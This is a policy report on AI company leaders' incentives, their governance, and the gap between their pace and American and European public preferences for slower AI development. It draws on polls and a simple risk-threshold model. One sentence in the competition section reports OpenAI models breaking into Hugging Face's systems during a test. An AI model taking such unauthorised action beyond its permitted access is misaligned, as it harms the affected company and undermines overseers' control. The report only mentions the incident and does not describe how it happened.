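# AI company leaders' incentives and the public's preference for caution

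## Who decides how fast AI advances, and what a gap with the public would mean

Building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models takes computing power that only a few companies can afford. At each company, a small group of executives decides when to train the next model, when staff may start using it and when to release it to customers. Polls show that many people want slower development. Whether the executives' own interests push them to move faster depends on what they stand to gain, what they believe about the risk, what their rivals are doing and whom they answer to.

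### The companies and their leaders

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The five that matter most here are all American or American-owned. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, although it held only 26% of the stock in October 2025.
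- Anthropic makes Claude. Dario Amodei is chief executive. A body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Demis Hassabis leads it, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it.
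- Meta makes the Muse assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes through a special class of shares.
- xAI makes Grok. The rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk runs SpaceX and, by the count in Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, was to control 85% of its votes.

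AI company leaders differ in how much control they have over their companies. Musk and Zuckerberg can each outvote all their other shareholders combined. Hassabis works for a parent company. Altman answers to a board that the Foundation picks, but he also sits on the Foundation's board. Amodei answers to a board whose majority the trustees choose, though the trustees cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

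### Escalation decisions

An escalation decision is a choice to train, use internally or release a more capable model, or to do so sooner, when the company could have waited. Similarly, a company that holds off because its chips have not arrived is not being cautious, since it could not have gone ahead.

Such a choice first comes up at the start of a large training run. On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably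 it does what its developers intend). He had already called for a slowdown in a September essay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Starting in January will be an escalation decision, just as starting in November would have been, because Anthropic could wait longer.

Next, the company uses the model internally, a step outsiders rarely see. A model can do damage at this stage, which is easy to overlook because no customer has it yet, and it can also help build its successor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. When they used it, new kinds of failure appeared that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. By September 2026, OpenAI had also announced that it had reached its goal of an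 "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company with such a tool can speed up its own research without releasing anything.

Most frontier companies have a safety framework, a published set of rules on which tests and safeguards must come before they train or release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets thresholds for capabilities that could add to the risk of severe harm, and commits the company to test for them during development and again before deployment. Someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation's board can hold back a release. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had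 formally requested a delay twice.

A company can also escalate by loosening a safeguard, which lets it train, use or release a new model sooner than its old rules allowed. These cases are the hardest to establish. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of having done this in May 2026, when it published a second and, they argue, weaker document that lacks the older Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. In the new document, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI says that it is a way of explaining the company's practices under new laws and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Both accounts could be accurate. The critics worry that, because breaking the newer document exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law, the company has more reason to follow it than the older one.

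A company can be cautious about each release without slowing the pace of development, so people who want AI to develop more slowly may get very little of that from excellent release testing. For example, a company might finish a model in March, spend two months testing it and adding filters, and release it in May. If its researchers use the model every day in the meantime and the next training run starts on schedule, the frontier moves as fast as it would have otherwise. The delays Kolter described were delays of releases. Anthropic's six weeks came at the start of training, so they bear on pace, even though Amodei's stated reasons were security and alignment, not slowness for its own sake.

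### Principals, agents and the public

Economists call someone who makes decisions on another party's behalf an agent, and they call the other party the principal. The agent has its own interests and information. In a delivery firm, for example, the owner is the principal and the van driver is the agent. The owner cannot watch the driver all day, so the driver might take long lunches or wear out the brakes. Much of the theory is about how principals can pay and supervise agents to prevent such behavior.

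Suppose the van's route goes through a village where the residents want it to drive slowly past the school. They didn't hire the driver, don't set the driver's pay and can't fire anyone. The owner wants the parcels delivered. A driver who serves the owner perfectly may well be the one who goes through the village fastest, so better supervision by the owner would not help the villagers and might make things worse.

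The public is in the villagers' position. It is not the legal principal of any frontier company. Under the law of Delaware, the usual legal home of large American corporations, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and the courts read "stockholders" narrowly. The Delaware judge Laster (2024), in *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss*, rejected a suit by a Meta stockholder who also owned shares across the wider economy. The man's complaint was that Meta's directors pursued Meta's value at the expense of everything else he owned. Laster held that directors serve the stockholders of their own corporation, as stockholders of that corporation. If an investor's other holdings fall outside the duty, the safety of a stranger with no shares falls outside it too. (SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but there too directors owe their duties to the corporation and not to the public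 at large.)

Outsiders have other protections, since companies must obey regulations and can be sued for the harm they cause. Open Casebook, a law textbook, describes shareholder primacy, the idea that directors run a company for its shareholders, as holding "within the boundaries of contracts and regulations". Where a legislature has set no rule about when to train a model, those boundaries leave directors wide discretion. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware quoted in Delaware Lawyer (2022), has argued that directors may weigh other people's interests only as a means to stockholder welfare. He bases this on the statute, which gives only stockholders the power to vote and to sue to enforce directors' duties.

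OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The governing statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, also requires directors to weigh the interests of everyone materially affected by the company's conduct, including the public. But the public can't enforce these duties. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. To do so, they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

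OpenAI has gone further on paper. When it restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that on safety and security its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain calls the public the company's "beneficiaries", an apt word because beneficiaries don't give orders. A director could follow the mission while supporting a pace that most people say they don't want, if the director sincerely believed that pace would benefit humanity most.

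The law leaves leaders plenty of room to be careful. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to shareholders, as NDTV Profit reported. But the public has no right to that caution, even though it carries much of the risk. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and conceded that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. Investors who read about these risks can decline to buy shares, but people who never considered buying them are still exposed to the harm an incident could cause.

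### Three sources of a gap

If AI company leaders choose a faster pace than the public would, they might have different goals or different beliefs about the risk, or they might share the public's goals and beliefs but face competitive pressure. People often treat these explanations as one, but they require different remedies.

A party's risk threshold is the highest probability of disaster at which it would still go ahead. Suppose the public's threshold for a new model is 1%, and the public thinks the real chance of disaster is 5%, so it wants to wait. A leader who also thinks the chance is 5% but would accept 10% has different goals. That leader may expect a fortune or a place in history if things go well, or may simply care more about getting medical cures sooner. A leader who shares the 1% threshold but puts the chance at 0.5% has different beliefs. A leader who agrees with the public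 on both numbers may still go ahead, because a rival will build the same model anyway and holding back would barely reduce the danger. Most members of the public might do the same in that leader's position.

All three appear in what people in the industry say. Amodei has written of AI's risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, which looks like a disagreement about facts. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That does not strictly contradict Amodei, whose claim depends on people making the right choices, but Hubinger sounds much less optimistic.

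Competition comes up at least as often. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which reported the remark, takes its title from a standard puzzle in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. Amodei made a related point when he called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Governments reason this way too. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not.

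Statements like these are weak evidence on their own, since they can fit more than one explanation. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work so that society and alignment research could catch up. If the company was sincere, it was asking for a way out of a race. The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), which quotes the statement, offers the less flattering explanation that a pause is convenient for a company that already has billions of dollars coming in and would like its competitors to stop.

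Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. In the van example, if the driver earns a bonus for early deliveries, we could remove the bonus and see whether the van slows down. If it does, the driver's goals were part of the reason for the speed. If the driver thinks the road is safe and the villagers don't, we could show both the same accident records and brake tests and see whether their views move closer together. If the driver blames a rival firm, we could put a speed limit on every van, then see whether the driver slows down without complaint and whether the driver had campaigned for or against the limit.

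For AI companies, the matching evidence would be comparisons between leaders with larger and smaller personal stakes, probability estimates from leaders and the public before and after they see the same test results, and a record of what each company does when a rival slows down or a legislature proposes a rule that binds everyone. On the last point, the New York legislator Alex Bores argued in remarks reported by Axios that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. This is evidence against the view that competition alone keeps OpenAI from being more cautious, but it isn't decisive, because a company can want a common rule and still think a particular bill is bad.

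The explanations also overlap. A driver on a bonus has a reason to believe that the brakes are fine, so a difference in goals can show up as a difference in belief. With competition, it also matters why the driver minds losing to the rival. Staying ahead may really protect the village if the other firm's vans have no brakes, but a driver who won't slow down even when the other vans are just as safe is after the contract.

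## Surveys of what the public wants and what insiders believe

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the US and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About a quarter thought the pace was about right (27%, according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too fast.

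Reuters and Ipsos finished a poll of 1,277 adults on September 20, 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had all spoken in favor of pacing development. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These headlines did not create the public's worry, because earlier polls had already found it. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) got 71% from a similar question.

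Some polls ask whether people want AI development to slow down, not just whether they think it is moving too fast. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing it would be good or bad, 55% said good, 13% said bad, and about a third weren't sure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18, in which most wanted development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely.

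The British research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico from September 13 to 15. Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the large benefits to come. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and support for continuing ranged from about 30% to 40%, according to the Greek newspaper To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). In the US, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). A pause was the most popular answer in these countries, but it usually fell short of a majority.

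### The trend since 2021

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, even though AI models have improved enormously, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Among adults under 30, however, concern kept climbing and reached 55% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

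The share of Americans who told Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach. *Americans distrust AI giants* (Axios, 2023) reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Reuters and Ipsos found a narrower margin three years later, though the questions differed. The data fit better with a public that made up its mind in 2023 and has mostly kept the same view than with one that has grown steadily more alarmed.

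Some of these polls are more reliable than others. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) included only surveys that recruit people at random. He found five, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and in all of them more Americans were negative about AI than positive. He left out polls that use panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. By this standard, the AP-NORC and Pew polls deserve more weight than the CBS poll, which used a YouGov panel that people sign up for.

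Nearly all of this evidence is American or European. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of the survey literature by a research organization in Oxford, warns against generalizing from the US and Britain, where most of the research comes from. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). People can feel positive about AI and still want it to come more slowly, and according to YouGov, majorities of 55% to 73% in seven European Union countries put effective regulation ahead of encouraging development. But a frontier company that slowed down to suit American opinion might disappoint many people in other parts of the world.

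### How wording and trade-offs move the answers

The size of the majority favoring caution depends heavily on what alternative pollsters offer. In May 2025, the market research firm Harris, working with Axios, asked 2,123 adults whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" (quoted in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025) or move fast and accept mistakes (as described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). Few people will favor accepting mistakes. *Trump and AI* (2026) simply asked 1,007 likely voters whether they prioritized safety or innovation. The table shows these polls beside the autumn 2026 questions, for US respondents only.

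| Choice offered | Pollster and date | Cautious answer | Opposite answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly and get it right, or go fast despite errors | Axios Harris, May 2025 | 77% | 23% | The Daily Beast |
| Prioritize safety or innovation | Online poll of likely voters, Sept 2026 | 76% | 12% | *Trump and AI* |
| Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the world | Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026 | 73% | 23% | The Straits Times |
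| Development is too fast or too slow | AP-NORC, Sept 2026 | 64% | 8% | Labow |
| Slowing down would be good or bad | Reuters/Ipsos, Sept 2026 | 55% | 13% | The Straits Times |
| Pause to cut risks, or continue for the benefits | Public First, Sept 2026 | 48% | 31% | The Blaze |

Support for caution falls by nearly 30 points from the top of the table to the bottom. The questions at the top give caution no downside or make the alternative sound reckless, while those at the bottom ask respondents to endorse a specific action and tell them it means giving something up. The cautious side leads on every question, so it seems clear that the public prefers caution, but how strongly is much less certain. Quoting the 77% as the share of Americans who want a slowdown overstates the support for one.

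None of these questions closely matches an escalation decision. Pollsters asked about "AI development", and respondents could have been thinking of chatbots in schools, data centers near their homes or the next frontier training run. In early 2026, Fox News asked voters about the *use* of AI in the United States, and 6 in 10 said it was moving too quickly, about the same as for development. Perhaps people want both to slow down, or perhaps many don't distinguish between them. If they don't, a company that delayed its releases but kept training on schedule might satisfy a lot of the people who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

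American leaders usually argue against slowing down by saying that China wouldn't, an argument that seems to persuade voters less than it persuades politicians. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In an AP-NORC poll on government priorities, 81% rated keeping AI under human control as highly important and 45% said the same of competing with China, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. The AI Policy Institute tested five wordings of the "better us than China" argument in September 2023, and a majority rejected each one, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

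In the CBS poll, most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible for a while, because American companies could slow down by a few months and still keep their lead over Chinese developers. After that, both are possible only if China slows down too. People who hold both views want something close to what Altman and Amodei say they want, a slower pace that doesn't mean losing. The CBS poll didn't measure how many of them would still want American companies to slow down once the lead was gone. Public First's polling came closer to measuring this. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% would accept their country falling behind for the sake of safety, but nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought the US shouldn't let itself fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Canadians and Britons have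 no lead to lose, which makes falling behind easier to accept.

The public expects most from AI in health. Annenberg, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, according to The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Respondents to the CBS poll also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, which is part of why so few wanted AI stopped. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a poll of 2,000 adults commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Majorities considered the benefits of advanced AI a good reason to develop it and the risks a good reason to hold back. People who accept both arguments could favor either side once they see what each choice would require them to give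 up.

These polls show that the public leans toward caution, but not how much people would give up for it, because none of the pollsters asked about a specific tradeoff. They could have asked, for instance, whether respondents would wait five more years for a cancer treatment if waiting cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 1%. A conjoint experiment would test such tradeoffs systematically. Researchers show each person pairs of imaginary policies that differ in several features at once, such as the length of a delay, the reduction in risk, the effect on jobs and whether China goes along. Each person picks one policy from each pair, and the researchers use thousands of these choices to work out how much of one feature people will trade for another.

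Much of the public's wish for slower AI may come from worries other than catastrophe, such as job losses. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. In the CBS poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October asked about specific dangers separately. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 33% that humans would go extinct.

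Better safety testing alone wouldn't close this gap. Suppose a frontier company proved that its next model couldn't cause a catastrophe. A leader who cared only about catastrophic risk would then go ahead at full speed, but a truck driver who expects to lose his job to the model would still want it to come later.

### How much people care, and whom they trust

A preference can be widespread without much affecting how people vote. The campaign group that Alex Bores launched in September 2026 commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). The ranking is more believable because it is awkward for the sponsor, which wants politicians to take AI seriously.

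GZERO Media (2026) reports, by contrast, that just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The different time frames may explain much of the contrast. People may see AI as a large problem over five years but worry more about grocery bills this month. If so, politicians who ignore AI today lose few votes, and executives have little reason to expect a law soon that would force them to slow down.

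Polls find widespread distrust of both AI executives and the government. Euronews (2026) reported that majorities of the 1,088 respondents to a CNBC and Generation Lab poll distrusted each of nine industry leaders to act responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei, who has called for a slowdown more loudly than most of the others, and 65% distrusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the lowest share for any of the nine. In Pew's 2026 report, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Voters in the December Fox News poll split almost evenly when asked who should oversee AI, with 28% naming the tech industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. AI leaders can therefore get a fairly clear idea from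 polls of how fast the public wants development to go, but not of who it wants to enforce that pace.

### Why people who use AI can still want it to slow down

Skeptics of these polls point out that people keep using AI even though they say they fear it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. By March 2026, 27% said they had never used AI, but 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year before, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

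Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group that resists new regulation, thinks people are afraid of AI before they have much experience with it. He noted that in every country Public First polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. He expects them to worry less once they use it.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users have highly positive opinions of AI, although they are a fairly small group. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it every day, so the pattern doesn't show that using it changed anyone's mind. In contrast, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 34% of its heaviest users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative and 23% positive. Gallup found that people in rich countries with many daily users tended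 to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). And if experience calmed people down, Pew's measure of concern should have fallen while millions of Americans were trying AI for the first time, but it rose from 50% to 52%.

People can reasonably keep a ChatGPT subscription and also support a rule that slows all AI companies down. A blunter version of the objection is that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they tell pollsters. Economists often prefer to infer what people want from what they buy, a method called revealed preference, because buying costs money and talking doesn't. The method works well when a purchase gets the buyer the thing in question. If someone says they hate fast food and eats it every day, we should doubt them.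 But a person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without slowing AI development, because one customer among hundreds of millions can't alter OpenAI's training schedule.

In the village from the van example, residents order parcels too. They order them because parcels are useful, and a family that stopped wouldn't make the van slow down outside the school. Nobody would take their orders as proof that they don't mind the speeding. (All the orders together do pay for the van, just as subscriptions and investors' hopes of more subscriptions help to pay for the next training run. That is a reason for the residents to want a speed limit, since none of them can fix the problem by ordering less.)

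People seem to distinguish between what is good for them and what is good for society. In the October ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* from November 2025, 50% called AI good in daily life and 37% called it good for society. People can also like today's models without wanting the next ones, because slowing the development of frontier AI wouldn't take away any product they already have.

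People's use of AI is still good evidence that they wouldn't accept losing the AI they have, which agrees with the CBS finding that few want AI stopped. It is also a reason to be a little wary of the most extreme answers. In Public First's US poll, 17% said AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity. If one American in six really believed that, AI would surely not come last on a list of 13 issues. Some of these people were probably expressing general dread, and online polls can exaggerate rare and extreme opinions, as the Holocaust example shows.

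### Whether insiders expect less harm or more benefit

Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the results of the 2023 AI Policy Institute poll seemed to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Insiders might think AI is less dangerous than the public does, or they might agree about the danger but expect AI to do much more good.

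The best direct comparison is a pair of surveys that Pew ran in the second half of 2024 and published in April 2025. They covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among the speakers and authors at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect fewer jobs, at 64% compared with 39% of the experts. The public was most hopeful about medicine, but still less so than the experts, 84% of whom expected a positive impact. Among the public, 44% expected a positive impact and 19% a negative one, according to a later Pew Research Center round-up.

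About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. Both groups could be right. A machine-learning researcher in 2024 had excellent reasons to expect AI to be good for her career, and a call center worker had good reasons to expect the opposite. If so, part of the apparent disagreement about AI is a correct perception by both groups that the gains and losses will go to different people, and better information wouldn't remove that part.

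A little over half of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far, almost the same share as among the public. About 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This gap could arise because working for a company makes people trust companies more, because people who distrust companies stay in universities, or because company staff know about safeguards that outsiders can't see.

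The largest survey of researchers on the risk of catastrophe, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023, drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Yet when asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current speed and about 38% chose faster. Most people would see a 5% chance of extinction as a strong reason to slow down, but many researchers who presumably took that risk seriously still didn't want to. The benefits they expect from AI seem to be a large part of the reason. The survey predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, and only about 15% of the researchers who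 received it responded.

These numbers are harder to compare with the public's beliefs, because pollsters mostly ask people to choose verbal descriptions instead of giving probabilities. In Public First's US sample, besides the 17% who thought destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as Roser reported. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly report a risk in the first poll or concern in the second. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about likelihood instead, and estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Opinion may well have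 shifted since, but the contrast suggests that being concerned about extinction from AI doesn't necessarily mean thinking it likely.

Some company leaders have publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 10% or more. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at around 10% or 20%. Hassabis has declined to give a figure but called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Among senior staff, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is the best known.

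These numbers aren't directly comparable, since "really badly" covers more than extinction and Hubinger's estimate has a deadline that Musk's lacks. They also come from people with a commercial interest in AI. Max Junestrand, who runs the AI company Legora, told Politico that he thought much of the talk about AI's dangerous abilities was marketing, meant to make the products sound powerful. In all six countries Public First surveyed, though, people leaned toward thinking that AI workers' warnings were sincere. The estimates are also self-selected, because an executive who considers the danger negligible has little reason to publish a percentage. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has played down the risks without giving one. People who signed the July 2026 staff petition or quit in protest also selected themselves.

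Even with all these discounts, the published estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders press ahead because they think AI is safe. Amodei's 25% is far above the median researcher's 5%. If leaders mean what they say, they differ from the public mostly in how much benefit they expect, in how much danger they think the benefit justifies, or in believing that rivals would create the same danger anyway. The public expects modest benefits. In the ABC poll, 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs. People who expect so little from AI have no reason to accept even a small chance of disaster for it, but a person who expects it to cure most diseases might accept a large one.

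Pew's figures show that insiders and the public disagree about the risk of job losses and other everyday harms from AI. There is only weak evidence that insiders see a lower risk of catastrophe than the public does, and Amodei and Musk may see a higher one.

This evidence relies on researchers, conference speakers and a few outspoken executives to stand in for the people who make escalation decisions. No one appears to have published a representative survey of those people, and it would be difficult to do. There may be only a few dozen of them across the frontier companies, so a few refusals could spoil the result, and lawyers would advise a chief executive who is about to sell shares to the public against answering. Pollsters could at least survey a larger group of senior staff anonymously, using the same wording the public heard for AP-NORC's question about pace and Public First's choice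 between pausing and continuing.

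## Principal-agent models of an executive's choice to go ahead or wait

Nobody has surveyed the people who make escalation decisions, but economists have spent half a century modeling how people act when others bear part of the losses from their choices. Most of these models describe managers and owners in ordinary companies, but each isolates a factor that could lead an executive to go ahead when the public would rather wait.

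### Where a risk threshold comes from

Suppose a party gains G if a launch goes well, loses L if it ends in disaster, and puts the probability of disaster at q. If the party waits, it gains and loses nothing. The launch goes well with probability 1 − q, so the party expects to gain (1 − q)G and to lose qL. It prefers to launch when the expected gain is larger, which simplifies to:

q < G/(G + L)

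The right-hand side is the party's risk threshold. G and L measure, on a single scale, everything the party cares about, including money, health, reputation and staying alive.

Suppose anyone would lose 100 in a disaster, and a citizen expects to gain 1 from a new model. The highest chance of disaster she would accept, her threshold, is 1/101, or about 1.0%. An executive who expects to gain 10 has a threshold of 10/110, or about 9.1%. If both put the chance of disaster at 5%, the executive launches the model when the citizen would have waited. The table shows the effect of changing G, L and the believed q.

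| Decision-maker | G | L | Risk threshold | Believed q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 5% | Wait |
| Executive who gains ten times as much | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 5% | Go ahead |
| Executive who bears a tenth of the loss | 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 5% | Go ahead |
| Executive who gains more and loses less | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5% | Go ahead |
| Executive with the citizen's stakes but more optimism | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | Go ahead |

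Only the ratio of G to L matters, so multiplying the gain by ten has the same effect as dividing the loss by ten. All four executives launch, and someone who saw only the launches couldn't tell them apart, but they would react differently to new evidence. If a test that everyone trusted put the chance of disaster at 3%, the optimist would stop and the other three would still launch. If it put the chance at 0.5%, the citizen would want to launch too.

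These numbers are invented, and real values of G are hard to guess. Money matters less the more of it people have, so a billionaire who doubles her fortune may gain very little. Much of an executive's extra gain might have to come from fame, power or the satisfaction of having built the AI. G also varies among citizens. Someone with a disease that the next model might help to cure could have a G of 50 and a threshold of 33%, well above the executive's threshold.

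Escalation decisions are often about when to launch rather than whether to launch. Suppose a year's delay reduces each party's gain by a tenth but makes the launch safer. The citizen would wait if the delay cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points or more, while the executive who gains 10 would need a cut of about 0.9 points. If a year of safety work could cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%, the citizen would prefer to wait, but the executive would prefer to launch now.

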